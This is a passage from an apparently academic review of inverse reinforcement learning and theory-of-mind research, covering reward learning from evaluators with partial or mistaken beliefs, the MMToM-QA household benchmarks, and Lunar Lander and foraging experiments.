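and the only solution is p = 5 and q = 1.

If she had thought P and Q equally likely, "one" would have been worth 3 and "two" 6. "Two" is then always worth twice as much as "one", so the observer learns only the total. The solution also depends on the two programs together being worth the sum of their separate values. If they are more useful in combination, there are three unknowns and only two equations.

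In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant either installs a package silently or skips it, and the log is the same either way. The evaluator's choices would reveal any change to the returns except one, which no sum of rewards for individual states can produce, so the choices leave no ambiguity about the returns.

Lang and colleagues also tested the idea on two installation tasks, each with two settings, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they set. A learner that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three of the four cases, while one that assumed the evaluator saw everything found it in none. The remaining ambiguity explains the one failure. The researchers put one of the three successes down to luck, because some ambiguity remained there too. Knowing the evaluator's beliefs doesn't guarantee an improvement, since they also give an example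 in which some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than assuming the evaluator saw everything would.

### Small errors about the evaluator's beliefs

At best, an observer will know an evaluator's beliefs approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. The error in the inferred return is at most the size of the error in the beliefs, times the size of the true return, times a factor that depends on the evaluator's true beliefs. This factor can be very large when those beliefs almost leave an ambiguity.

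An error of three percentage points about the evaluator's belief matters much more when that belief is close to even odds, where P and Q can't be separated. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that "one" means program P, and the observer thinks she is 77 per cent sure. The observer infers that she values P at 5.2 instead of 5. If she is 55 per cent sure and the observer thinks she is 52 per cent sure, the observer infers that she values P at 8 and Q at −2, and concludes that she dislikes Q when she actually wants it.

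### Features instead of whole histories

Lang and colleagues concede that people don't assign probabilities to everything that might have happened in a complex environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead represents a belief as a list of features and how strongly the evaluator thinks each is present. She gives each feature a value, and her score for what she saw is the sum of those values, each weighted by how strongly she thinks the feature is present. The true return is the same sum, weighted by how strongly each feature is actually present.

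In one example, a child named Alice scores four stories. The observer knows how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction Alice sees in each. She gives a score of 1 to a story with one unit of non-linear storytelling and one of moral instruction, and a score of 4 to a story with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral instruction. Subtracting twice the first story's units and score from the second's leaves one unit of non-linear storytelling and a score of 2. That unit is therefore worth 2 to her, and a unit of moral instruction is worth −1. The other two stories give the values of rule-breaking and scariness.

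Four scores are enough because Alice's beliefs cover all four features. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if unlimited feedback leaves no doubt about the return. This holds whenever the features of every possible course of events are a weighted combination of feature lists that the evaluator has believed in at some point.

One example of an incomplete model is an evaluator who checks code and misses a security flaw. Suppose she values working code at 4 and a flaw at −6, so she gives the faulty code a score of 4. If she never notices a flaw in any code, her scores contain no information about flaws, and a return function that rewards flaws fits her feedback. If she notices a flaw in one other working program and scores it −2, the observer can infer that she values a flaw at −6. Her earlier mistake does no harm as long as the observer knows she missed the first flaw. An observer who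 thought she had seen both flaws would have two contradictory scores for the same features.

The evaluator could see the flaw but missed it because she didn't understand what she was looking at. Lang and Forré's model treats the flaw as if she couldn't see it, just as Laidlaw and Russell's model treats the electrocardiogram that the doctor ignored as if he couldn't see it.

### A broader model in place of the true one

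An observer usually won't know which features an evaluator uses or how strongly she believes in each. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model can replace hers. They require the substitute to cover the true model, meaning that for any values she might hold, it can reproduce both her scores and the true returns.

If the substitute is also complete, every set of values that reproduces her scores gives the correct returns. Because the substitute covers her model, at least one set of values gives both the right scores and the right returns. Any other set with the same scores also gives the right returns, because in a complete model, differences that don't change the scores don't change the returns.

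A broader model is more likely to cover the evaluator's, but its ambiguity is at least as large. This is the trade-off in Manski's law of decreasing credibility.

Lang and Forré illustrate the trade-off with a robot hand that has to press a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator watches from below, so she can't tell how far up the hand or the button is. The observer's model distinguishes every position, although the evaluator cares only about where the hand is relative to the button. Without further assumptions, the observer can't rule out that the evaluator likes a press in one position and dislikes its mirror image, since the two look the same from below and their values cancel in her scores. The ambiguity disappears once the observer assumes that mirror images have the same value and that only presses can earn a reward.

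Lang and Forré also suggest building a substitute from a large AI model, using its internal activity as the list of features. To represent what the evaluator believes, the developers could give the model only the record she saw, prompt it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They would then find the feature values that reproduce her scores and apply those values to the full record.

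Lang and Forré don't test the proposal, and call the step of imitating the evaluator's beliefs its most speculative part. A model may write what a person would write without representing the situation as that person does. Their theory also requires the substitute to cover the evaluator's beliefs exactly, and they leave the approximate case to future work. Most of the theory assumes the evaluator gives numerical scores. Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant, and that constant can distort the returns unless the feature strengths always add up to the same total.

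### When the observer's model of events is wrong

The observer can also misjudge what the evaluator believed by misunderstanding how the hidden state changes. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies an observer who estimates the dynamics and the observation rule from data, then uses them to reconstruct the evaluator's beliefs by Bayes' rule. Part of the error in the inferred reward shrinks as the evaluator makes more comparisons. Another part comes from inaccuracies in the estimated model and remains no matter how many comparisons she makes. A third part comes from a correction that keeps the estimate stable when data are limited.

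Every update with the wrong model adds a new error to the reconstructed belief. Zolnouri and Cayci show that these errors stay within a fixed limit, on average, if

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the world starts from two different hidden states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations overlap. Both lie between 0 and 1.

The condition excludes any hidden fact that never changes, because κ_P is then 0 and the left-hand side is at least 1. It also excludes the maintained bus engine. With a 5 per cent chance of going bad and a 1 per cent chance of recovering, κ_P is 0.06, so the condition would hold only if good and bad engines produced almost identical mileage. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the errors may still stay small in these cases, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

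Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the evaluator's choices follow correct Bayesian beliefs about the true dynamics, with no errors except softmax noise. Their bound doesn't apply if she has misunderstood how the system works.

### Evaluators who can't see what comes next

An evaluator often compares short clips of behaviour. She may see every detail of a clip and still have to guess what would happen afterwards. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three scores that she might use:

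- The partial return is the sum of the rewards within the clip.
- The cumulative advantage adds up, over the actions in the clip, how far each falls short of the best one available, counting everything she expects to follow.
- The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus V, the value she places on the clip's final state. V is her own estimate of the rewards still to come, and it can be wrong.

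Their example is a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. Suppose it starts in the second of seven squares in a row, loses 1 point per step, and gains 10 points for reaching the treasure in the seventh square. In clip A, the robot takes one step left. In clip B, it takes two steps right. One evaluator knows that the left end is a dead end. Another wrongly thinks that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right.

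| Score | A: one step left | B: two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, either evaluator | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage, dead end | −2 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage, wraps around | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return, dead end | 3 | 5 |
| Bootstrapped return, wraps around | 8 | 5 |

The partial return favours A whatever the evaluator believes, which is implausible for someone who wants the robot to reach the treasure. With the other two scores, her choice depends on her belief. Those two scores rank the clips the same way here because they differ only by the value she gives the starting square, which is the same for both clips.

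But they lead the observer to different conclusions. Suppose the evaluator who expects the robot to wrap around picks A. An observer who assumes cumulative advantage, and that the evaluator knows the true layout, can explain this only by a large reward at the left end, while one who assumes bootstrapped return can explain it by a high V for the first square.

The observer can learn about the reward by comparing clips that end in the same square. A one-step clip that ends in the fourth square always scores 1 more than a two-step clip that ends there, because V is the same for both and cancels. The observer can infer the penalty for a step from such comparisons without knowing what the evaluator expects to happen next.

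Lang and colleagues need to know the evaluator's beliefs because, in their model, her probabilities multiply the returns, and the observer can't separate the two without knowing one of them. Marklund and Van Roy don't need to know her beliefs because, in the bootstrapped return, a wrong belief about the future changes only a separate term, which the observer can estimate and then discard. They suggest that separating goals from beliefs may take weaker assumptions here than when the observer sees only a person's own actions, because a clip also shows outcomes.

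### What the separation assumes

Marklund and Van Roy prove the result from two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the evaluator's preferences between complete futures. The second is that she imagines one way for events to continue, the same for every clip, and prefers whichever clip leads to the better future. The continuation she imagines can be wrong, but where a clip ends must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. If both axioms hold, and a reward and V together account for all her preferences between clips, then that reward matches her goals.

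Under the second axiom, she can't learn from the clips. If a clip showed the robot bumping into the left-hand wall, a sensible evaluator would stop expecting it to wrap around, and her V for the first square would fall. Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension in which she is uncertain about the dynamics and updates her belief as she watches.

The researchers also simulated two evaluators who want a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom wrongly believes the robot can pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The observer recovered the same reward from both. To make the task harder, the researchers left out pairs of clips with the same ending, and the observer then needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning was slower when differences in V were larger, and faster when the observer saw only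 pairs of clips with the same ending. The simulated evaluators followed the bootstrapped return except for softmax errors, so the test shows that the method works for such evaluators but doesn't show that people choose this way.

The next table shows whether an observer with unlimited data would infer a reward that matches the evaluator's goals. In the two middle rows, the observer knows the true dynamics.

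| How the evaluator chooses | Observer assumes partial return | Observer assumes cumulative advantage | Observer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming bootstrapped return is the safest choice because it includes partial return as the special case where V is zero. An observer who assumes partial return when the evaluator is thinking ahead can mistake a means for an end. In chess, the observer may conclude that the evaluator wants to capture the queen for its own sake, when she only wants to win.

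No assumption in the table helps if the evaluator chooses by cumulative advantage and has wrong beliefs. If she thinks the robot can wrap around, she sees a push against the left-hand wall as the best move from the first square. The observer then learns to reward the push itself, and a robot trained on that reward stays at the wall. To test whether real evaluators choose this way, an experimenter would need to show them clips with different starting points, because both scores can lead to the same choices when the clips start at the same point.

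Marklund and Van Roy's model assumes that the evaluator sees the whole clip, and they suggest combining it with Lang and colleagues' model to cover an evaluator who sees only part. The combined model would lose some of the original's simplicity, because two clips might end in the same state without the evaluator realising it. Her expectations about the future would then differ between the clips and no longer cancel, so the observer would again need to know what she believed about the part she didn't see.

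## Household activity: systems that infer goals and beliefs from video and text

An observer who sees which cupboards someone opens while searching a kitchen can often work out what she believes about the places she hasn't looked. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether computer programs can do this too. A program gets a video of a person looking for something at home, a written description of the scene, or both, and answers questions about what she wants and where she thinks it is. The person makes mistakes only because she doesn't know where things are, and later systems have mostly kept that restriction.

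### Beliefs about where things are

Jin and colleagues model the person as a POMDP agent whose goal is a single object, such as a salmon. She sees everything in the room she is in except what is inside closed containers. An average home in the test has about 26 objects and 16 containers and surfaces, so a full belief would need a probability for each of about 10³¹ arrangements. The model instead uses a separate belief about each object's location, which takes only 26 × 16 = 416 probabilities.

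With separate beliefs about each object, she learns nothing about where one object is from finding another. A real person who opens a cupboard and finds the plates would expect the bowls to be nearby. The observer also assumes that she starts out thinking each object is equally likely to be in any possible place. This fixed prior suits a visitor better than someone who lives there and put the salmon in the fridge.

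### Karen opens the oven and closes it

In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it without taking anything. The question is whether she has been trying to get a salmon or a plate.

To see how an observer could answer, suppose, using invented numbers, that each object could be in any of five closed places and that at each step Karen has a 95 per cent chance of doing something that serves her goal.

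1. Karen opens the oven. She gives it a one-in-five chance of holding the salmon and the same chance of holding the plate, so she is equally likely to open it under either goal. The odds stay at 1 to 1.
2. She sees the cupcake and the plate. She is now certain where the plate is, and gives each of the other four places a one-in-four chance of holding the salmon.
3. She closes the oven. She would do this 95 per cent of the time if she wanted the salmon, but only 5 per cent of the time if she wanted the plate. The odds are now 19 to 1 in favour of the salmon.
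4. She moves on to a cupboard. The same reasoning multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 1.

In general, the observer compares two hypotheses, each made up of a goal g and a current belief b, by multiplying three ratios:

- the probability of her latest action under g₁ and b₁, divided by its probability under g₂ and b₂;
- the probability of holding belief b₁ after what she has seen, divided by the probability of holding b₂;
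- the probability of all her earlier actions under g₁, divided by their probability under g₂.

The second ratio rules out beliefs that conflict with what she has seen, such as thinking the oven is empty after looking inside.

Finding the probability of an action normally requires solving a planning problem for every hypothesis, but Jin and colleagues' system, BIP-ALM, uses a language model instead. They trained two small ones, GPT-J and LLaMA 2, on 20,000 examples of what a simulated person did, given her goal, her belief and the state of the home. When Karen opens and closes the oven, the trained LLaMA 2 gives a ratio of 1.32 in favour of the salmon. If the two goals start out equally likely, this makes the salmon 57 per cent likely, compared with 95 per cent at the same point in the constructed example. Scoring depends only on which answer is rated more likely, so both figures count as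 correct.

The first action may account for part of the difference. The language model assigns a higher probability to opening the oven if Karen wants the plate, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the plate inside. But Karen hasn't looked inside yet, so the plate's being there can't have influenced her. The language model's input includes both the true state of the home and her belief, and here the model seems to have relied on the true state.

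In another example of false belief from the test, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. If she wants a water glass, the test's correct answer is that she thinks there is one in the microwave. But BIP-ALM represents a belief as a list of places where the object could still be, so "she thinks it is there" means little more than that she hasn't ruled the microwave out. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the glass is in the microwave may sensibly open it without believing the glass is there. Much of what counts as false belief in the test could therefore be ignorance.

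### How people and programs scored

The main test has 600 questions about 134 videos, which Jin and colleagues made with a household simulator. Half the questions are about goals and half are about beliefs. Each has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers recruited 180 people online to answer a sample of 120 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from participants who had both video and text.

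| | All questions | She is about to open a container that lacks the object | She closes a container without taking anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 96.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4V | 44.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 76.7 | 68.0 | 72.0 |

GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for text and images, did far worse than guessing on the two harder types of question. Jin and colleagues suggest that it confused what the person believed with what was true, and assumed that she must want something in the container she had opened. These results date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about newer language models.

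People scored 82.5 with only the text and 68.9 with only the video, while the better version of BIP-ALM scored 71.7 and 61.2. The researchers helped BIP-ALM with the video by giving it the exact outline of each object and the person's exact posture, both of which a robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same model of the person but improves the estimates of how likely each action is. On planning tasks in a household simulator, the researchers found that smaller language models became less accurate as the number of steps grew, but the largest, with 405 billion parameters, did not. To avoid training such a large model, they train a small one and use the change in its probabilities to adjust the large one's. They multiply the large model's probability for each action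 by the small model's probability after training, divide by the small model's probability before training, and rescale the results to add up to one.

For example, suppose Karen wants the salmon, and the large model gives a 60 per cent chance that she closes the oven and a 40 per cent chance that she takes the plate. If training raised the small model's probability that she closes the oven from 50 to 80 per cent, the combined estimate is 86 per cent.

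This method scored 81.3 per cent on the full test, 4.6 points above BIP-ALM and about 12 points below people. Without the training, the largest model scored 69.4 and one with 8 billion parameters scored 65.2. Learning how the simulated person behaves therefore seems to have helped more than model size did.

### Language models that propose the hypotheses

The test question supplies the two options, a salmon and a plate, but outside a test nobody lists the possible answers. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to list possible preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under each one, then combine the estimates with Bayes' rule. This could help when an observer would otherwise never consider that Harold might be returning a library book, since the language model may well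 list that possibility.

Gelpí and colleagues first tried the method on a variant of the food-truck task. A walker chooses among a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant, but can't tell whether a restaurant is open until he reaches a room where he can see it. He walks past the Chinese restaurant until the Japanese one comes into view, then goes back and eats Chinese food. The language model GPT-4o had listed 20 hypotheses about his tastes.

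If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the sensible conclusion is that he likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined method gave this ranking a probability of 48.4 per cent, while GPT-4o gave it only 1.2 per cent when asked for the probabilities directly.

The same walk is puzzling if the Japanese restaurant is open, because ignorance can explain why he went to look but not why he left. The combined method gave the Japanese-first ranking 0.3 per cent, and divided 41.8 per cent among three other hypotheses: he chooses at random, his choice depends on his plans after lunch, or he isn't picky and takes whatever is convenient. An observer who rules out errors of reasoning has to treat his behaviour as noise, as the first hypothesis does, or as unusual preferences, as the other two do.

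The researchers also tested seven language models on ten such walks. With GPT-4o, the method's conclusions correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. Smaller language models did much better when Bayes' rule was calculated with ordinary arithmetic than when they had to apply it themselves. On the MMToM-QA goal questions, given only text, the method scored 67.5 per cent using GPT-4, compared with 34.0 for GPT-4 alone and 74.0 for people. It scored 80.4 when the person closed a container and took nothing, which is better than people did from text, but only 46.6 when the question specified a false belief.

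In a final study, a character called Alice, whose choices come from another language model, picks something to eat on four occasions. She gets food she really likes, Thai, only once. On the other three occasions, illness, her location or the available options get in the way. The combined method gave 37.1 per cent to two of her true preferences, while direct questioning gave them 4.7 per cent and favoured plain or comfort food. In this study, the observer must allow for limits on what Alice can do rather than for facts she doesn't know.

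### Language models that write the agent

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, use the language model more extensively. It reads the instructions and pictures that human participants saw and writes a program that lists the objects, the rules for each action, what the agent can see, and the goals, beliefs and costs to consider. An inverse planning engine then runs on that program.

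On the original food-truck animations, the system's predictions correlated at 0.80 with people's judgements of belief and 0.75 with their judgements of desire. OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before answering, reached 0.52 and 0.45. When Ying and colleagues kept the program but had the language model that wrote it draw the conclusions in place of the Bayesian calculation, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19, so a correct description of the situation was not enough on its own.

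Baker and colleagues' hand-built model had reached 0.78 for beliefs and 0.91 for desires. The comparison is rough because Baker and colleagues left out the five walks with no rational explanation, while Ying and colleagues used all 78 animations.

Writing a new model for each case lets the system adapt when a sentence changes the rules. In one set of mazes, a player collects coloured keys to open doors on the way to a gem. For one path, people thought gem B was the most likely goal if each key opened only one door. When the instructions said that a key could open several doors, they thought gems A and B were almost equally likely. The synthesised model made the same change, while o3 and the other language models favoured B under the new rule. Across the mazes with reusable keys, the system's correlation with people was 0.75 and o3's was 0.52, though o3 did about as well as the system on the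 other kinds of maze.

The language model determines which goals, beliefs and costs the program includes, but not how the agent reasons. The engine always assumes that the agent's beliefs agree with what the agent has seen, and that the agent acts efficiently apart from softmax noise in its choices. The program could not represent a forgetful player, even if the instructions described one. It also assumes that the player has understood the rule about keys.

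### Learning beliefs from repeated walks

All these systems calculate what a person would do under each hypothesis. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, instead train a neural network to estimate beliefs and desires directly from a record of someone's movements. Their simulated pedestrians walk to 24 places, such as classrooms and food outlets. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. The network takes ten of the pedestrian's walks, plus five recent ones and the start of the current one, and estimates what the pedestrian likes and which places they think are closed. It then uses both estimates to predict where they are going.

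The main clue to a false belief is a change of habit. If someone used to go to a café often but hasn't been lately, they may wrongly think it has closed. That inference is sound in the simulator, where each pedestrian's preferences never change, but a real customer may have stopped going because they grew tired of the coffee.

The network had trouble identifying agents' beliefs even when it was trained with their actual beliefs as labels. Its F1 score for false beliefs, which combines the share of its "believed closed" judgements that were right with the share of such beliefs that it found, was 33.3 per cent. Removing the belief estimate changed the network's accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point, while removing the desire estimate reduced it substantially.

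Doering and colleagues also edited the estimated beliefs and desires and measured how this changed the destination predictions made halfway through a walk. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as believed closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Replacing the estimated desires with a liking for another type of place shifted between 14 and 34 percentage points of probability to that type. Belief estimates improved when the researchers made more of the pedestrians' beliefs false, but beliefs remained harder to learn than desires.

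A hand-written rule that does not model beliefs, and only assumes that people take short routes to places they often visit, correctly predicted 34.8 per cent of destinations halfway through the walk and 93.1 per cent at the end. The network correctly predicted 36.3 and 55.6 per cent. Accurately predicting where someone is going is therefore weak evidence that a system has inferred what they believe.

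### Mistakes the characters never make

The characters in the main MMToM-QA test make mistakes only because they don't know where something is. A planning program chooses their actions, and they don't forget which cupboards they have checked, overlook a plate in plain view, go to the wrong drawer out of habit or give up early. Doering and colleagues' pedestrians stray a little from the shortest route, but their only systematic mistake is to think that an open place is closed.

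In MMToM-QA, the same restriction also determines which answers count as correct. Jin and colleagues write the questions using what they call an ideal observer, which has access to what the character has seen and to the character's planning program. It runs the program under each possible goal and belief and keeps the combinations that fit the character's actions. Each question has one answer from this set and one that the observer has ruled out.

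For example, Charles walks past the fridge without opening it, searches two cabinets and heads for the dishwasher. If he wants a salmon, the correct answer is that he doesn't think there is one in the fridge. Everyone who answered this type of question with both video and text agreed with the answer key. But a real person might have been thinking about something else when he passed the fridge so, as with the food-truck walks, people's agreement doesn't show that the inference would be correct.

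Allowing for one ordinary lapse weakens the conclusion about Karen considerably. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that she looks into the oven and fails to notice the plate. If she wants the plate but misses it, she will behave exactly like someone looking for the salmon. The probability that she closes the oven and moves on while wanting the plate is then

0.1 × 0.95² + 0.9 × 0.05² ≈ 0.09

instead of 0.0025. The odds in favour of the salmon fall from 361 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The original calculation treated closing the oven and moving on as two separate slips, but a single oversight can cause both. Baker and colleagues included such oversights in their model of the student looking for lunch, whereas the characters in MMToM-QA see everything that isn't shut away.

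Forgetting can mislead the observer further. If Karen wants the salmon but returns to the oven because she forgot she had checked it, an observer who rules out forgetting will count her return as evidence that she wants the plate or the cupcake.

A system could score 100 per cent on these questions by reasoning correctly about a person whose only problem is missing information. That would show that the system can apply the assumption of hidden-state ignorance, but not that the assumption suits real people. Some of the systems could be adapted to other kinds of error. BIP-ALM takes its action probabilities from a trained language model, so training on real households could in principle make those probabilities reflect how often people forget or overlook things. Gelpí and colleagues' language model could propose "she has forgotten" as a hypothesis. But if the tests never include such errors,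 learning about them would do little to improve a system's score.

### Recordings of real people

Jin and colleagues made a smaller test from real behaviour. Three people who had never used the simulator steered a character around two new homes to reach goals the researchers had assigned. The test had 40 videos and 120 questions. BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 scored 77.0 per cent, almost the same as on the main test, while GPT-4V scored 48.9 per cent.

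This is some evidence that the restriction works when people search an unfamiliar home for an assigned object, where missing information is likely to be their main difficulty. The participants had no household habits to follow and no reason to want anything other than the assigned object. Three people are also too few to show how much searchers differ.

The researchers wrote these questions by the same method as before. If they applied it strictly, they could not have written a question about any moment when no combination of goal and belief explained what a player did, because the ideal observer would have had no correct answer. The test could then contain real behaviour but leave out the behaviour that would count against the model.

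In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) recorded how long people playing a treasure game watched another character before searching for a hidden amulet. A rational planner that lacked only the hidden facts predicted these times, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 in each of four experiments.

Everyday behaviour is harder to use because, as Doering and colleagues point out, real movement data don't record what people believed or wanted. They suggest looking for events that reveal when people learned something, such as a transport disruption announced at a known time. If a commuter changes route only after the announcement, the timing suggests she had believed the service was running. If she has read the announcement and still walks to the closed station the next morning, ignorance of the closure can't explain her trip.

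## Lunar Lander and foraging: wrong beliefs about how the world works

Someone playing the computer game Lunar Lander can see everything that matters: the craft, its tilt, the ground and the two flags to land between. New players often crash anyway because they misjudge how the craft will move when they fire an engine. This violates the first of the six assumptions about the person, that they know the dynamics, even though no state is hidden from them.

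Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such players as people who plan well with the wrong rules. They compare these players to a driver who skids on an icy road, and cite a classic study in which people underestimated inertia when judging how projectiles move. The bus engine proof assumed that the manager knew how engines wear. Here the observer knows the real dynamics and has to find out which dynamics the player believes.

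### Working out which rules a player believes

The observer first watches the player perform tasks with known rewards and looks for rules under which the player's actions would be sensible. The observer then uses those rules to infer what the player wants in a new task.

Suppose training task i has the known reward Rᵢ. If T is the dynamics the player believes in, the value of action a in state s is

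Qᵢ(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ log Σₐ′ exp Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

The logarithm is the value of continuing from s′ with softmax choice. Each task has its own Q, but the player believes in the same T in every task. The observer therefore searches for a single T that maximizes the probability of the actions across all tasks.

Only the player's choices help with this search, because they depend on where the player expected the craft to go. Where it actually went after each thrust is evidence about the real rules.

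A single training task isn't enough to identify a player's beliefs about the rules. Suppose a player on a grid is heading for the bottom left corner and keeps pressing the same key. She may believe that the key moves her down one square, but a belief that it takes her straight to the corner would explain her choice at least as well. Reddy and colleagues point out that, with one task, the observer can always assume the player believes her actions lead to the best possible next state. A second task, in which she uses the same key to reach a target just below her, would be evidence against the jump, because jumping to the corner would carry her past the target.

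Counting unknowns, as Rawat and Rust do, gives a rough idea of how many tasks the observer needs. Reddy and colleagues use a grid of 49 squares with four keys. Without restrictions, the player's beliefs about where each key leads from each square contain 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free probabilities. The choice frequencies in one task give 49 × 3 = 147 numbers. The observer would therefore need 64 tasks to match the number of unknowns, but the grid has only 49 possible targets.

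Reddy and colleagues therefore also try assuming that the player expects each key to do something that one of the four keys really does. She may think that "left" moves her down, but not that it moves her three squares. This restriction leaves 49 × 4 × 3 = 588 unknowns, and four tasks would provide that many constraints.

### Simulated players with scrambled keys

The researchers tested the method on two simulated players who had the keys mixed up. One mixed them up the same way everywhere on the grid, while the other mixed them up differently in different squares. The observer's estimates became more accurate with more tasks, and were better for the player with the consistent mix-up. Restricting the possible rules also improved the estimates for that player, but had mixed effects for the other.

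In another simulation, the player moves a point to a target. The keys change the point's velocity, so it keeps drifting after she lets go. She thinks the keys move the point directly and it stops when she releases them, so the point swings back and forth around the target or leaves the screen. The observer correctly inferred that she believed the point had no inertia.

The third test was whether knowing the rules a player believes helps an observer learn her rewards. An observer who assumed the player knew the real rules learned the wrong rewards. An observer who first estimated the rules the player believed from tasks with known rewards, then used them on the new task, recovered accurate rewards. An observer who tried to learn rules and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than with the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues link this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's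 theoretical analysis of why it is hard to infer someone's rationality and rewards from the same behaviour.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses behaviour with known rewards, but trains a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, so the observer doesn't need a model of what people believe. However, the program doesn't show why someone failed. It might correctly infer that a player wants to land between the flags without showing whether she needs practice, an explanation of the controls or a slower game.

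### Twelve people land a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander. After 9 to 18 practice attempts, each played 45 times without help and 45 times with it, some starting with help and others without. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known reward.

Seven parameters control the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. The observer compared 100 random combinations of them to find the physics under which the players' actions would have been closest to optimal. Game speed mattered much more than the other parameters, so the researchers also varied it alone. The players' actions best fit a game slower than the real one. Forces are weaker in a slower game, which fits the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity.

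The program used this result to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the program predicted where the craft would have gone in the slower game, then fired whichever engine would bring the real craft closest to that position. It didn't need information about which site the player was aiming for.

With help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. If the help had no effect, differences this large would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments. The craft moved 30 per cent more slowly on average, and players took 84 actions a minute, up from 18. Their agreement that the game had carried out the actions they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

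The results are good evidence that a slower game explains the players' actions better than the real one, and that help based on the slower game works, but weaker evidence that the players believed the game was slower. A player who knows exactly how the craft will fall, but takes a second to find the right key, would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones take too much calculation.

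The experiment compared the help only with no help, so its success doesn't show what the players believed. A program that slowed and steadied the craft might have worked whatever their beliefs. A more direct test would be to pause the game and ask players to mark where the craft will be one second later. If they believe the game is slower than it is, their marks should be too close to the craft's current position.

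### A forager who expects food too soon

In Lunar Lander, the player has wrong beliefs about the rules but can see the whole state. *Inverse Rational Control*, by Zhengwei Wu, Paul Schrater and Xaq Pitkow, adds hidden state to this kind of wrong belief. A simulated animal looks for food in two boxes. Food appears in an empty box and disappears from a full one at fixed rates, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it is full. The animal can press a button to open a box, walk, or rest. It knows the structure of the task but may be wrong about the rates and the reliability of the colours.

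Food gives the animal a reward of 1, and opening a box reduces its reward by 0.3. At each step, food has a 15 per cent chance of appearing in the first box and a 5 per cent chance of disappearing from it, but the animal thinks these chances are 20 and 10 per cent. If we ignore the colours, this is the chance that the box is full again after the animal empties it:

| Steps since the animal emptied the box | Real chance of food | Chance the animal expects |
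|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 37% | 44% |

Suppose the animal considers only the next press and never slips. It opens the box once it thinks the chance of food is above 30 per cent, which happens after two steps. If it believed the correct rates, it would wait three steps.

An observer who assumes that the animal knows the real rates will see it open the box at a 27 per cent chance of food but not at 15 per cent, and will conclude that the penalty for opening the box is between 0.15 and 0.27, when it is really 0.3. Because the animal overestimates the chance of food, it looks less reluctant to open the box than it is.

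Wu and colleagues avoid this error by estimating the animal's assumed rates and its costs together. The observer starts with a guess at all the parameters and works out which beliefs the animal probably held at each step. The observer then adjusts the parameters to make those beliefs and the animal's actions more probable, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

After 5,000 steps, the estimates were close to the simulated animal's true parameters. The fitted animal apparently expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original did, and a larger penalty for pressing offset this. When the researchers simulated the fitted animal, it chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited about as long between presses. They expect more data to reduce the errors in the estimates.

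### Fireflies in virtual reality

Wu and colleagues' observer can see the colours that the animal sees. But in many experiments, some of the uncertainty comes from the animal's own senses, and the observer has no record of it. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) studies this case with a task that neuroscientists already give to animals. A "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual world, and the animal has to steer towards that spot and stop nearby. There are no landmarks, so the animal must use the apparent motion of the ground to judge how far it has travelled.

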